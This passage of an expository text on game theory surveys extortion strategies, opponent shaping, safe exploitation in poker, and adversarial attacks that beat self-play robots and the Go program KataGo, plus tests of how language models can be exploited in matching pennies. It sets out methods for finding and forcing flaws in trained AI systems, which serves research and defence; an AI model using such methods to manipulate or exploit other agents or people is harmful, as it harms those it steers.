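The optimizers above profit by changing their behaviour over time. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, found a way to profit from an adapting opponent with a rule that never changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players repeat the game many times, and the extortioner chooses each move by looking only at the previous round:

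| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

This rule forces a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs. If $s_X$ is the extortioner's long-run average and $s_Y$ the opponent's, then

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1),$$

whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner gets three times as much as its opponent above that level.

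The reason is a simple piece of bookkeeping. For each possible outcome of a round, take the probability that the extortioner cooperates next and subtract 1 if it has just cooperated. Over a long game these differences must average to zero, since the extortioner's overall rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The probabilities in the table are chosen so that, after every outcome, the difference equals

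$$\tfrac{1}{26}\left[(u_X-1)-3\,(u_Y-1)\right],$$

where $u_X$ and $u_Y$ are the payoffs in that round. After mutual cooperation, for example, the difference is 11/13 − 1 = −2/13, and the formula gives (2 − 6)/26, which is the same. Because the differences average to zero, the expression in brackets does too, and that is the relationship above.

An opponent can only raise its own payoff by raising the extortioner's payoff three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages 21/11 (about 1.91) per round and the extortioner 41/11 (about 3.73). An opponent who gradually adjusts its strategy towards whatever pays better, which Press and Dyson call an "evolutionary" player, can end up cooperating in every round without noticing what the extortioner is doing. The extortioner only needs to know that the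 opponent will follow its own interest, not how it learns.

Whether extortion works depends on what the extortioner's opponent adjusts. A no-regret learner that chooses between cooperating and defecting in each round would not end up cooperating, because defecting earns more against any given move. If it always cooperated with this extortioner, it would have an external regret of 1.64 a round. The learner therefore moves towards defection, the extortioner soon does the same, and both then average about 1 a round. The learner escapes extortion but earns less than the 1.91 it would have had by giving in, because regret doesn't account for how the extortioner reacts.

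An opponent who understands the situation can also refuse on purpose. Press and Dyson compare its position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing lowers the opponent's average payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner can adapt as well, a credible refusal may bring better terms. When two extortioners meet, each forces the other's gain above 1 to be a third of its own. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so each player averages 1.

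People do refuse to give in to extortion. In an experiment reported in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), volunteers played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did, because people withheld cooperation even when this lowered their own payoffs. An extortionate rule can therefore outscore every opponent and still be a poor choice for someone who wants a high total payoff.

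Extortion also becomes harder in larger groups. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014) extended the theory to any number of players in *Cooperation and Control in Multiplayer Social Dilemmas*. One of their examples is the public goods game, in which each of $n$ players decides whether to contribute one unit. The contributions are multiplied by a factor $r$ and shared equally among all players. An extortioner now tries to earn a fixed multiple of the others' average payoff. For $n=2$ there is no upper limit on this multiple, but for larger groups the equations allow at most

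$$\frac{r(n-1)}{r(n-1)-n}$$

when the denominator is positive. With $r=1.6$, the limit is 16 for three players, about 3.3 for ten and about 2.7 for a hundred. The extortioner's only threat is to withhold its own contribution, which costs each of the others $r/n$, and this amount shrinks as the group grows.

### Learning agents that shape each other

Press and Dyson derived their rule with algebra, but an agent can also learn how to influence another learning agent, which researchers call opponent shaping. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained agents that take the opponent's next learning step into account. Each agent estimates how its strategy will change that step, and adjusts its strategy to do well afterward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two of these agents learned to cooperate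 and to answer defection with defection.

This method requires a model of how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement by treating an entire match as a single move in a larger game. The shaping agent plays many matches against an opponent that learns between them, and is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its total payoff over the whole series. Against simple learners, it learned to extort without being programmed to. When two shaping agents trained together, they learned to cooperate.

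Newer work applies the idea to language models and similar systems. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi report that language-model agents can steer other learning agents towards exploitable play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, and towards better joint results in cooperative games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents against varied opponents, and the agents learned to adapt within a single match without changing their parameters. This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion. But when two such agents trained against each other, each tried to shape the other, and the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

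## Modelling an opponent, and the risk the modeller takes

Instead of steering an opponent, a player can estimate how the opponent currently plays and choose the best response to that estimate. Researchers call this opponent modelling. An equilibrium strategy is safer in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can win less than possible against a weak opponent. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) gives the example of a poker opponent who always folds. The best response is to raise every hand, but an equilibrium strategy sometimes folds its bad ones. A strategy fitted to the opponent wins more, but it is no longer an equilibrium strategy, so the opponent may be able to beat it by playing differently.

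### Being taught and then exploited

Suppose the opponent uses the rock-paper-scissors mix from the introduction, with rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A player who notices this and always plays paper wins 0.25 a round on average, or 10 over 40 rounds. If the opponent then switches to scissors, it wins 1 a round and cancels the player's gain in ten rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem". The opponent gains overall if the player keeps playing paper for more than a quarter as many rounds after the switch as before it.

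An alert player would react quickly to a run of scissors, because five in a row had a probability of only about 0.001 under the old habit. But a subtler opponent could swap the frequencies of rock and scissors, and always playing paper would then lose an average of 0.25 a round. Even a player who knew exactly which change to look for would need about 17 rounds on average to gather 20-to-1 evidence of it, and would lose a total of about 4 in the meantime. A player who reacts to weaker evidence loses less to this trick, but will more often abandon a correct model because of a chance streak.

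The model can also be wrong without any deception. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the effect of such errors in two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded a large number of hands, typically 5 million, counted how often the program folded, called or raised in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. Winnings were in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The best response to A60, a badly flawed program, beat it by 2,170. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, although a near-equilibrium strategy beat it by 93.

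### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model $m$ with probability $p$ and can otherwise do anything. The player's strategy is then the $x$ that maximizes

$$p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y).$$

With $p=0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it gives a best response to the model. When the value of the game is 0, the second term is just $-(1-p)$ times the exploitability of $x$. For the opponent who favours rock, the solutions are:

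| Value of $p$ | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the maximum at a third of the exploitability. If the player instead mixed evenly in two thirds of the rounds and always played paper in the rest, they would be just as exploitable but would earn only 0.083. The restricted response earns more because it plays the extra paper entirely in place of scissors, which does worst against the model. It still plays rock as often as the even mix does, and rock beats an opponent who switches to scissors.

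Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted response does. A strategy that did would also have a higher payoff in the modified game, so the restricted response would not be that game's solution.

In the poker experiment, $p$ was chosen separately for each program so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets a hand. The averages below are over eight opponents: the seven programs and the near-equilibrium strategy.

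| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
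| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, so four of the seven restricted responses beat it overall and three did slightly worse. All seven did better than the near-equilibrium strategy against their targets. The cap of 100 applies to a simplified version of the game with about $6\times10^{9}$ states, in which the researchers computed the responses and their exploitability. The full game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, and the researchers note that the figures there may differ.

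A player usually won't have a model of the exact opponent it meets. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a program that held four restricted responses and chose among them according to how well each was doing. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs it had not modelled, it won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did. A version with four ordinary best responses did poorly. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) later refined the method by setting the probability $p$ separately at each decision point, so that the player can rely on the model more where it has more data.

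### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some expected loss if the opponent changes, but safe exploitation does not. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the goal of safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

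Risking only past winnings isn't safe, because the winnings may be luck. Suppose a player picks its move uniformly at random in the first round of rock-paper-scissors, plays paper in the second round if it won the first, and otherwise picks at random again. It wins the first round with probability 1/3, and an opponent who then plays scissors wins the point back. In all other cases the second round is worth 0 on average. The player's expected total is −1/3, less than the 0 it could have guaranteed. Ganzfried and Sandholm used a similar argument in 2011 to claim that safe exploitation is impossible.

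They later corrected this. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that it is possible in games where the opponent can make "gifts", meaning mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. Folding an unbeatable poker hand is a gift. The player keeps an account $k$ that starts at zero. In each round it can use any strategy $x_t$ whose exploitability is at most the current balance. After the opponent plays $a_t$, the player updates the account:

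$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t,a_t) - v.$$

The term $u(x_t,a_t)$ is an average over the player's own randomization, so a lucky win adds nothing to the balance. The balance never falls below zero, because a round can lower it by at most the exploitability of the strategy used. Over the whole match, the player's expected payoff equals the value of the game plus the expected final balance, so it is at least the value.

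Suppose we add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors that lets the opponent forfeit a round and lose 1. If the opponent forfeits once, the player's balance rises to 1 and it can risk playing paper in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, the balance rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, it falls back to 0 and the player has to mix evenly again. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the balance stays at 0, because every action does equally well against the even mix. An opponent who favours rock therefore gives no gift, and the player can't safely exploit that weakness. When the opponent's cards stay hidden in poker, as they often do, the player has to count only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw.

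This method needs a two-player zero-sum game, where the player can secure the value of the game on its own and gains whatever the opponent gives away. With three players, one opponent's mistake may benefit only the other opponent. In a variable-sum game, an opponent's mistake can lower both players' payoffs. A player can still guarantee its security level in these games, but it can't assume that an opponent's loss gives it a gain that it can safely risk.

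Another obstacle is that the player must already know an equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini note that safe methods have worked in small games, but that successful programs for no-limit hold'em compute an equilibrium using simplified versions of the game. The resulting strategy may already be exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore uses a weaker standard called adaptation safety, which requires only that trying to exploit the opponent does not make the player more exploitable.

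### Checking a strategy before playing it

Some newer methods limit the risk by testing the finished strategy, whatever model it came from. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe a program that looks for actions the opponent takes clearly more or less often than an equilibrium player would, builds a cautious model from them, and computes a restricted response. The program plays this response only if its exploitability, computed exactly, is within a budget. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the budget.

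Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc poker with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Over 24 opponents, it won an average of 0.209 chips a hand by the end of 800-hand matches, about 18% of the 1.169 that a perfect best response would have won. A player who used an ordinary best response to the same model in half of the hands, and an equilibrium strategy in the rest, won 0.227, but that player's exploitability reached 2.04, more than 13 times the budget. Li and Huang also tested the taught-and-exploited trap, using an opponent who showed a strong habit and then switched to a best response. This opponent cost the program 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same program without a budget.

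The guarantee is weaker than that of safe exploitation because the budget applies to every hand. At 0.15 chips a hand, the program could lose 120 chips over 800 hands in the worst case. The check also requires an exact best response, which takes 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc poker but is infeasible in the full-sized game.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the player a budget for a whole session. The budget limits how far the player's action probabilities can move in total from those of a fixed baseline strategy. The program estimates whether to depart from the baseline now or save the budget for later, and returns to the baseline if the opponent's recent behaviour differs too much from its long-run behaviour. In Leduc poker it caught 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, against 63% for a version that didn't plan ahead. The budget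 doesn't limit losses directly, because a small change in probabilities can lead to large losses in some situations. The paper's evidence on safety comes mostly from the opponents it tested.

Other researchers train a neural network to exploit weak play and rely on tests alone. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents. The agent remembers earlier hands, and they report that it exploits weak players, including unfamiliar kinds, without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. That result doesn't rule out the trap, since an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to find and punish the agent's habits.

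### How much the observations reveal

Even an opponent who never changes can be hard to model. Johanson and colleagues needed at least 1 million hands of poker to find a reasonable response to a fixed program. They collected these hands by having each program play against a trivial strategy that called and raised with equal probability, which produced a wide range of situations. They needed considerably more hands when they watched the programs play against themselves or against near-equilibrium strategies.

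Modelling an opponent takes a lot of data even in small games. Li and Huang estimate that their program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time. The number is high because the program monitors 30 such frequencies and allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm among them. It also ignores differences of less than 10 percentage points, so it has to measure this 18-point difference to within 8 points. Over 800 hands, it gets only tens of observations for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents whose play was slightly off everywhere, it found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, the researchers tested it against three opponents who made gross blunders in one rare situation. A best response would have won at least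 1.3 chips a hand, but the program won nothing extra because the situation didn't come up often enough.

A sensible starting guess helps when there is little data. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program starts its count with some number of fictitious hands in which the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy. Suppose there are 10 such hands and an equilibrium player would raise in half of them. If the real opponent raises in 3 of its first 10 hands, the estimate is 8/20, or 40%. If it raises in 300 of 1,000, the estimate is 30.2%.

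We still can't tell from the frequencies which hands the opponent raises with. An opponent that raises 30% of the time might do so with its best 30% of hands or with a mixture of strong hands and bluffs, and each requires a different reply. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest assuming the best 30% as a safe guess. More observations of the same kind would make the 30% figure more precise but would not identify the hands, because opponents don't show the cards they fold.

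A player can know exactly how an opponent chooses its moves and still not know how to beat it. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies a player who sees the opponent's moves but knows neither the rules of the game nor who won each round. The paper assumes a symmetric zero-sum game in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. Some opponents reveal the rules through their replies. For example, if an opponent always plays whatever beats the player's previous move, the player can try each of its $n$ actions once and note the replies. After $n+1$ rounds, it knows how to beat everything the opponent will play, and it wins every round from then on.

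An opponent who always plays the same action is even easier to predict, but a player can't learn from its moves what beats that action. Blum and Dutz also describe two situations that look identical. In one, the opponent plays ordinary rock-paper-scissors and always picks the best reply to the player's last move. In the other, wins and losses are reversed and the opponent always picks the worst reply. The opponent makes the same moves in both, but every winning answer in one loses in the other, so no strategy guarantees a positive average payoff. The paper also gives a six-action game in which a player with slightly wrong payoffs predicts every move correctly and believes it is winning every round, but it loses two rounds in three and ties the rest. A player who can see its own payoffs would notice this quickly.

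### When both players model each other

Prediction is harder if the opponent is also trying to predict the player. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), gives conditions under which both can succeed. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy for the repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, both eventually predict the course of play accurately and end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

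John Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard it is to satisfy such a condition. Suppose each player considers a set of strategies the other might use, and can learn to predict any of them. Suppose also that each set includes the strategy the other player really uses, as well as simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Nachbar proved that in many repeated games these assumptions contradict each other if both players best-respond to their beliefs.

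Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the player who wins when the coins match follows a deterministic strategy. The other player could use a variant of that strategy that works out the first player's next move and shows the opposite side. If the first player's set of opponent strategies includes this variant, the first player should learn to predict it and start matching its coin. But the variant is built to mismatch the first player's coin in every round. Randomizing doesn't help, since a player who could predict a deterministic opponent would have no reason to randomize.

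Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, chance adds a small amount to each payoff before the first round, and each player knows only its own payoffs. A perfectly rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. There is essentially no chance that the odds it predicts will match its payoffs this exactly, so both players make a definite choice in every round. If their predictions were accurate, each would be choosing the best reply to the other's actual choice. That is impossible in matching pennies, where one player always gains by switching. Their predictions must therefore be substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds, whatever learning rules they use.

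Both results rely on perfect best responses. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young relaxed this assumption. Each of their players responds almost optimally to a hypothesis about the opponent, tests it against recent play, and replaces it at random if it fails. With suitable settings, play is close to equilibrium most of the time. Players can also avoid the problem by using a no-regret algorithm, which needs no prediction and keeps its guarantee against any opponent.

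The impossibility results also require that both players keep adapting to each other, so they don't apply to an opponent with fixed habits. The poker programs that Johanson and colleagues modelled never adapted, and with enough hands a best response beat every one of them.

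## Trained game-playing systems that opponents learned to beat

Poker programs became much better at beating other programs after the ones that Johanson and colleagues modelled, but they did not become hard to exploit. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested four leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips. The programs used near-equilibrium strategies for simplified versions of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, each program matched the real situation to the closest one in its simplified game.

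The attack was local best response, the method that Timbers and colleagues later used for comparison. The attacker needs to know how likely the program is to fold, call or raise with each of the 1,326 hands it could hold. After every action, the attacker updates the probability of each hand. If a program raises 90% of the time with strong hands and 10% of the time with weak ones, and strong and weak hands were equally likely beforehand, then after a raise the odds are nine to one that the hand is strong. The attacker then picks the action that would earn it the most if either the program folded at once or both players only checked and called until the end.

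This crude method, which looks only one action ahead, beat all four programs heavily. Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in a 2016 computer poker competition, lost 4.02 and 3.30 big blinds a hand. Two older programs from the University of Alberta lost 5.06 and 4.79. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75, because they alternate between paying the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. In the competition, less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three programs. Slumbot beat Act1 there, but lost more than Act1 did to this method.

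Most of the loss came from treating different hands as identical. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Against an opponent limited to the same four actions, it would have lost at most 0.09 big blinds a hand. Against an opponent that used other bet sizes, it lost 2.40 big blinds a hand.

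Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, no longer has this problem. In 2015, a program called Cepheus essentially solved it. Computing the strategy took more than 900 years of processor time, and storing it took 11 terabytes. No-limit hold'em has too many decision points for the same approach.

### Robots that fall over and win

Local best response requires the target's exact probabilities, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker can succeed with much less information. Their targets were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attackers could play against the runner, whose policy was fixed, as often as they liked, but they couldn't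 see its internal calculations. They trained a new blocker by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for winning.

The new blocker won 86% of its contests, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. Training the blocker took about eight hours on four processor cores. It used 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the targets had needed.

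To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time, though it lost to an ordinary blocker more often than before. Seeing the contorted blocker had therefore been disrupting the runner's control of its own body. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of contests.

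The method worked less well when the adversary had fewer ways to mislead. In sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one target fell over while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other targets. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints, were harder to exploit than humanoids.

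Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against a mixture of the adversary and an ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the ordinary blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. When the researchers repeated the attack against the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had. It tripped the runner by lying in its way, so the extra training seems to have protected the runner against confusion but not against a physical obstacle.

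### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so a much stronger system might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them and try to control more of the board. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations improves on these suggestions. With 4,096 visits per move, a measure of the amount of search, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

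The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. They trained an adversary from scratch against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The researchers' first adversary took 20.4 days to train on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, territory that still contains enemy stones doesn't count. The researchers blocked this by adding a rule against early passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

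The researchers then repeated the attack on the protected program. Training the new adversary took 2,223 processor-days, 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and revealed a weakness that no simple rule could fix. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then gradually surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on expensive home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

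The adversary loses to human amateurs, which is good evidence that it exploits a particular flaw and doesn't simply play better Go.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several strong Go programs. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this flaw before.

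### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the loop attack was already under way. In May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a network using just 32 visits a move. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits a move.

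Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The table gives the results for newly trained attackers:

| Target | Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | Target's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice on loop positions | Loop | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice on loop positions | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
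| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on positions from both attacks above as well | Larger loop | 56% | 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | Small loop | 42% | 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | Stretched loop | 81% | 512 |
| New Go program | Different network design | Loop | 78% | 65,536 |

More search helped in some cases. The first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

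The gift attack was the only one that didn't use a loop. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead comes back to life. The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

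For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The program learned to beat each adversary it had faced, usually in more than 95% of games with 256 visits, but it did not learn to beat new ones. The stretched loop came from an adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. The defence still helped, since the same adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

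The last defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that such a network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

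According to the KataGo project's website, the version released in July 2026 was the first to support transformer networks, and the main self-play run was due to switch to them. The newest KataGo network with a published attack appears to be from May 2024, so it isn't known whether the current networks share the weakness. The 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that switching to transformers alone will remove it.

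### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that learns by self-play trains on the positions that its own copies produce. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with examples of the attack, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge looped groups, which are normally very rare. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position so badly that it always loses from there, but the position comes up in only one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would raise the program's win rate against its copies by at most 0.001 percentage points, but an opponent who can force the position would win every game.

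The copies also share their mistakes. A program that overlooks the danger to its own loop probably also overlooks the chance to capture its opponent's, so its copy may not exploit the mistake even when the position arises. Training against older versions of an opponent adds some variety, but the robots trained this way and were still exploitable. Idealized self-play would remove such weaknesses by approaching a Nash equilibrium, but real training can stall where no small change helps against a near-identical opponent.

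This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The defended versions of KataGo saw many looped groups in training and still lost to attacks that used loops of a slightly different size or shape. Human players hardly notice these differences, and novices can learn the defence from a short explanation. So the network also fails to generalize from the examples it trained on. Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause, but all the programs they tested had trained by self-play, so their experiments can't separate its effect from that of other features of deep learning.

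One possible remedy is to search for weaknesses during training. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a population of agents that included dedicated exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with such populations may produce more robust systems than plain self-play, but would take more computation. Even in the nine-round Go experiment, which used only one exploiter at a time, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

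Easier ways of finding flaws would therefore help defenders as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that works with any type of agent and searches directly for game situations in which a trained system fails, without first training an opponent. To exploit one of these situations, an attacker would still have to steer the game into it, but developers could train the system on them.

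### Frozen systems and systems that adapt

Every system described so far was fixed after training, so an attacker could fail against it thousands of times without the system adapting. Updating the system between releases, as KataGo's developers do, forces attackers to start again, but each new release is also fixed.

Developers often have good reasons to freeze a system. Gleave and colleagues point out that in safety-critical uses, developers normally test a system and then stop all further learning, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest that continuing to update the system while an attacker is probing it could be a defence, because a flaw might stop working before the attacker could make much use of it. However, a system that learns from its opponents gives them ways to influence it that don't work on a frozen strategy. An optimizer can steer a mean-based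 learner, and an opponent can teach a modeller a false habit.

Language models used as agents are an intermediate case, because their weights stay fixed during a game but their choices depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. An attacker who can open new conversations can therefore practice against the same starting state as often as necessary, even though the model adapts within each conversation.

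### Language models as opponents

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured how much an opponent could gain from six current models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They played an uneven version of matching pennies, with payoffs in hypothetical dollars. In one setting the payoffs were as follows, with the model's first:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
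|---|---|---|
| Model plays top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Model plays bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the model plays top exactly half the time, because any other frequency would give the opponent a clear best reply. The 80-dollar prize gives the model an incentive to play top more often. When the prize was this large relative to the others and the models were allowed to reason before answering, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

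An opponent who knew this would always play right and earn between \$19.50 and \$19.97 a round, instead of \$15 at the equilibrium. The model would get between \$10.03 and \$10.50. It could have guaranteed itself its security level of \$18.75 by playing top only one time in eight, so its strategy would cost it nearly half of that amount.

Many of the models' replies contained the right calculation. Foster read a sample of replies from the settings with larger prizes. In every Gemma and Qwen reply in it, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

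The models also had trouble randomizing without an opponent, even when the instructions gave them the probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, such as 10% for one letter, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter if they reasoned first. In a 50–50 task where they could see their previous choices, five of the six switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, a pattern that Shannon's relay machine from the 1950s would have picked up quickly.

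A tool that supplies random numbers fixed most of this second problem. With it, the models' average error in following given probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, though, the models could choose whether to use the tool, and Gemma drew a random number in only 7% of its decisions when the prizes were unequal. Even with the tool available, an opponent playing the best single reply to Gemma, Qwen, Gemini or Nemotron earned roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff, averaged over all versions of the game. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

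These were one-off choices, and Foster calculated the opponent's gains afterwards from recorded replies. He leaves open whether an opponent that adapts during play would learn to exploit the models. Work on repeated games suggests that it could take advantage of their slow adaptation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a standard strategy that switched to another partway through. It reports that the models noticed the change but took 24.5 rounds longer than human players to adapt. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent who builds up cooperation and then starts defecting earns 5 instead of 1 in each round until the model reacts.

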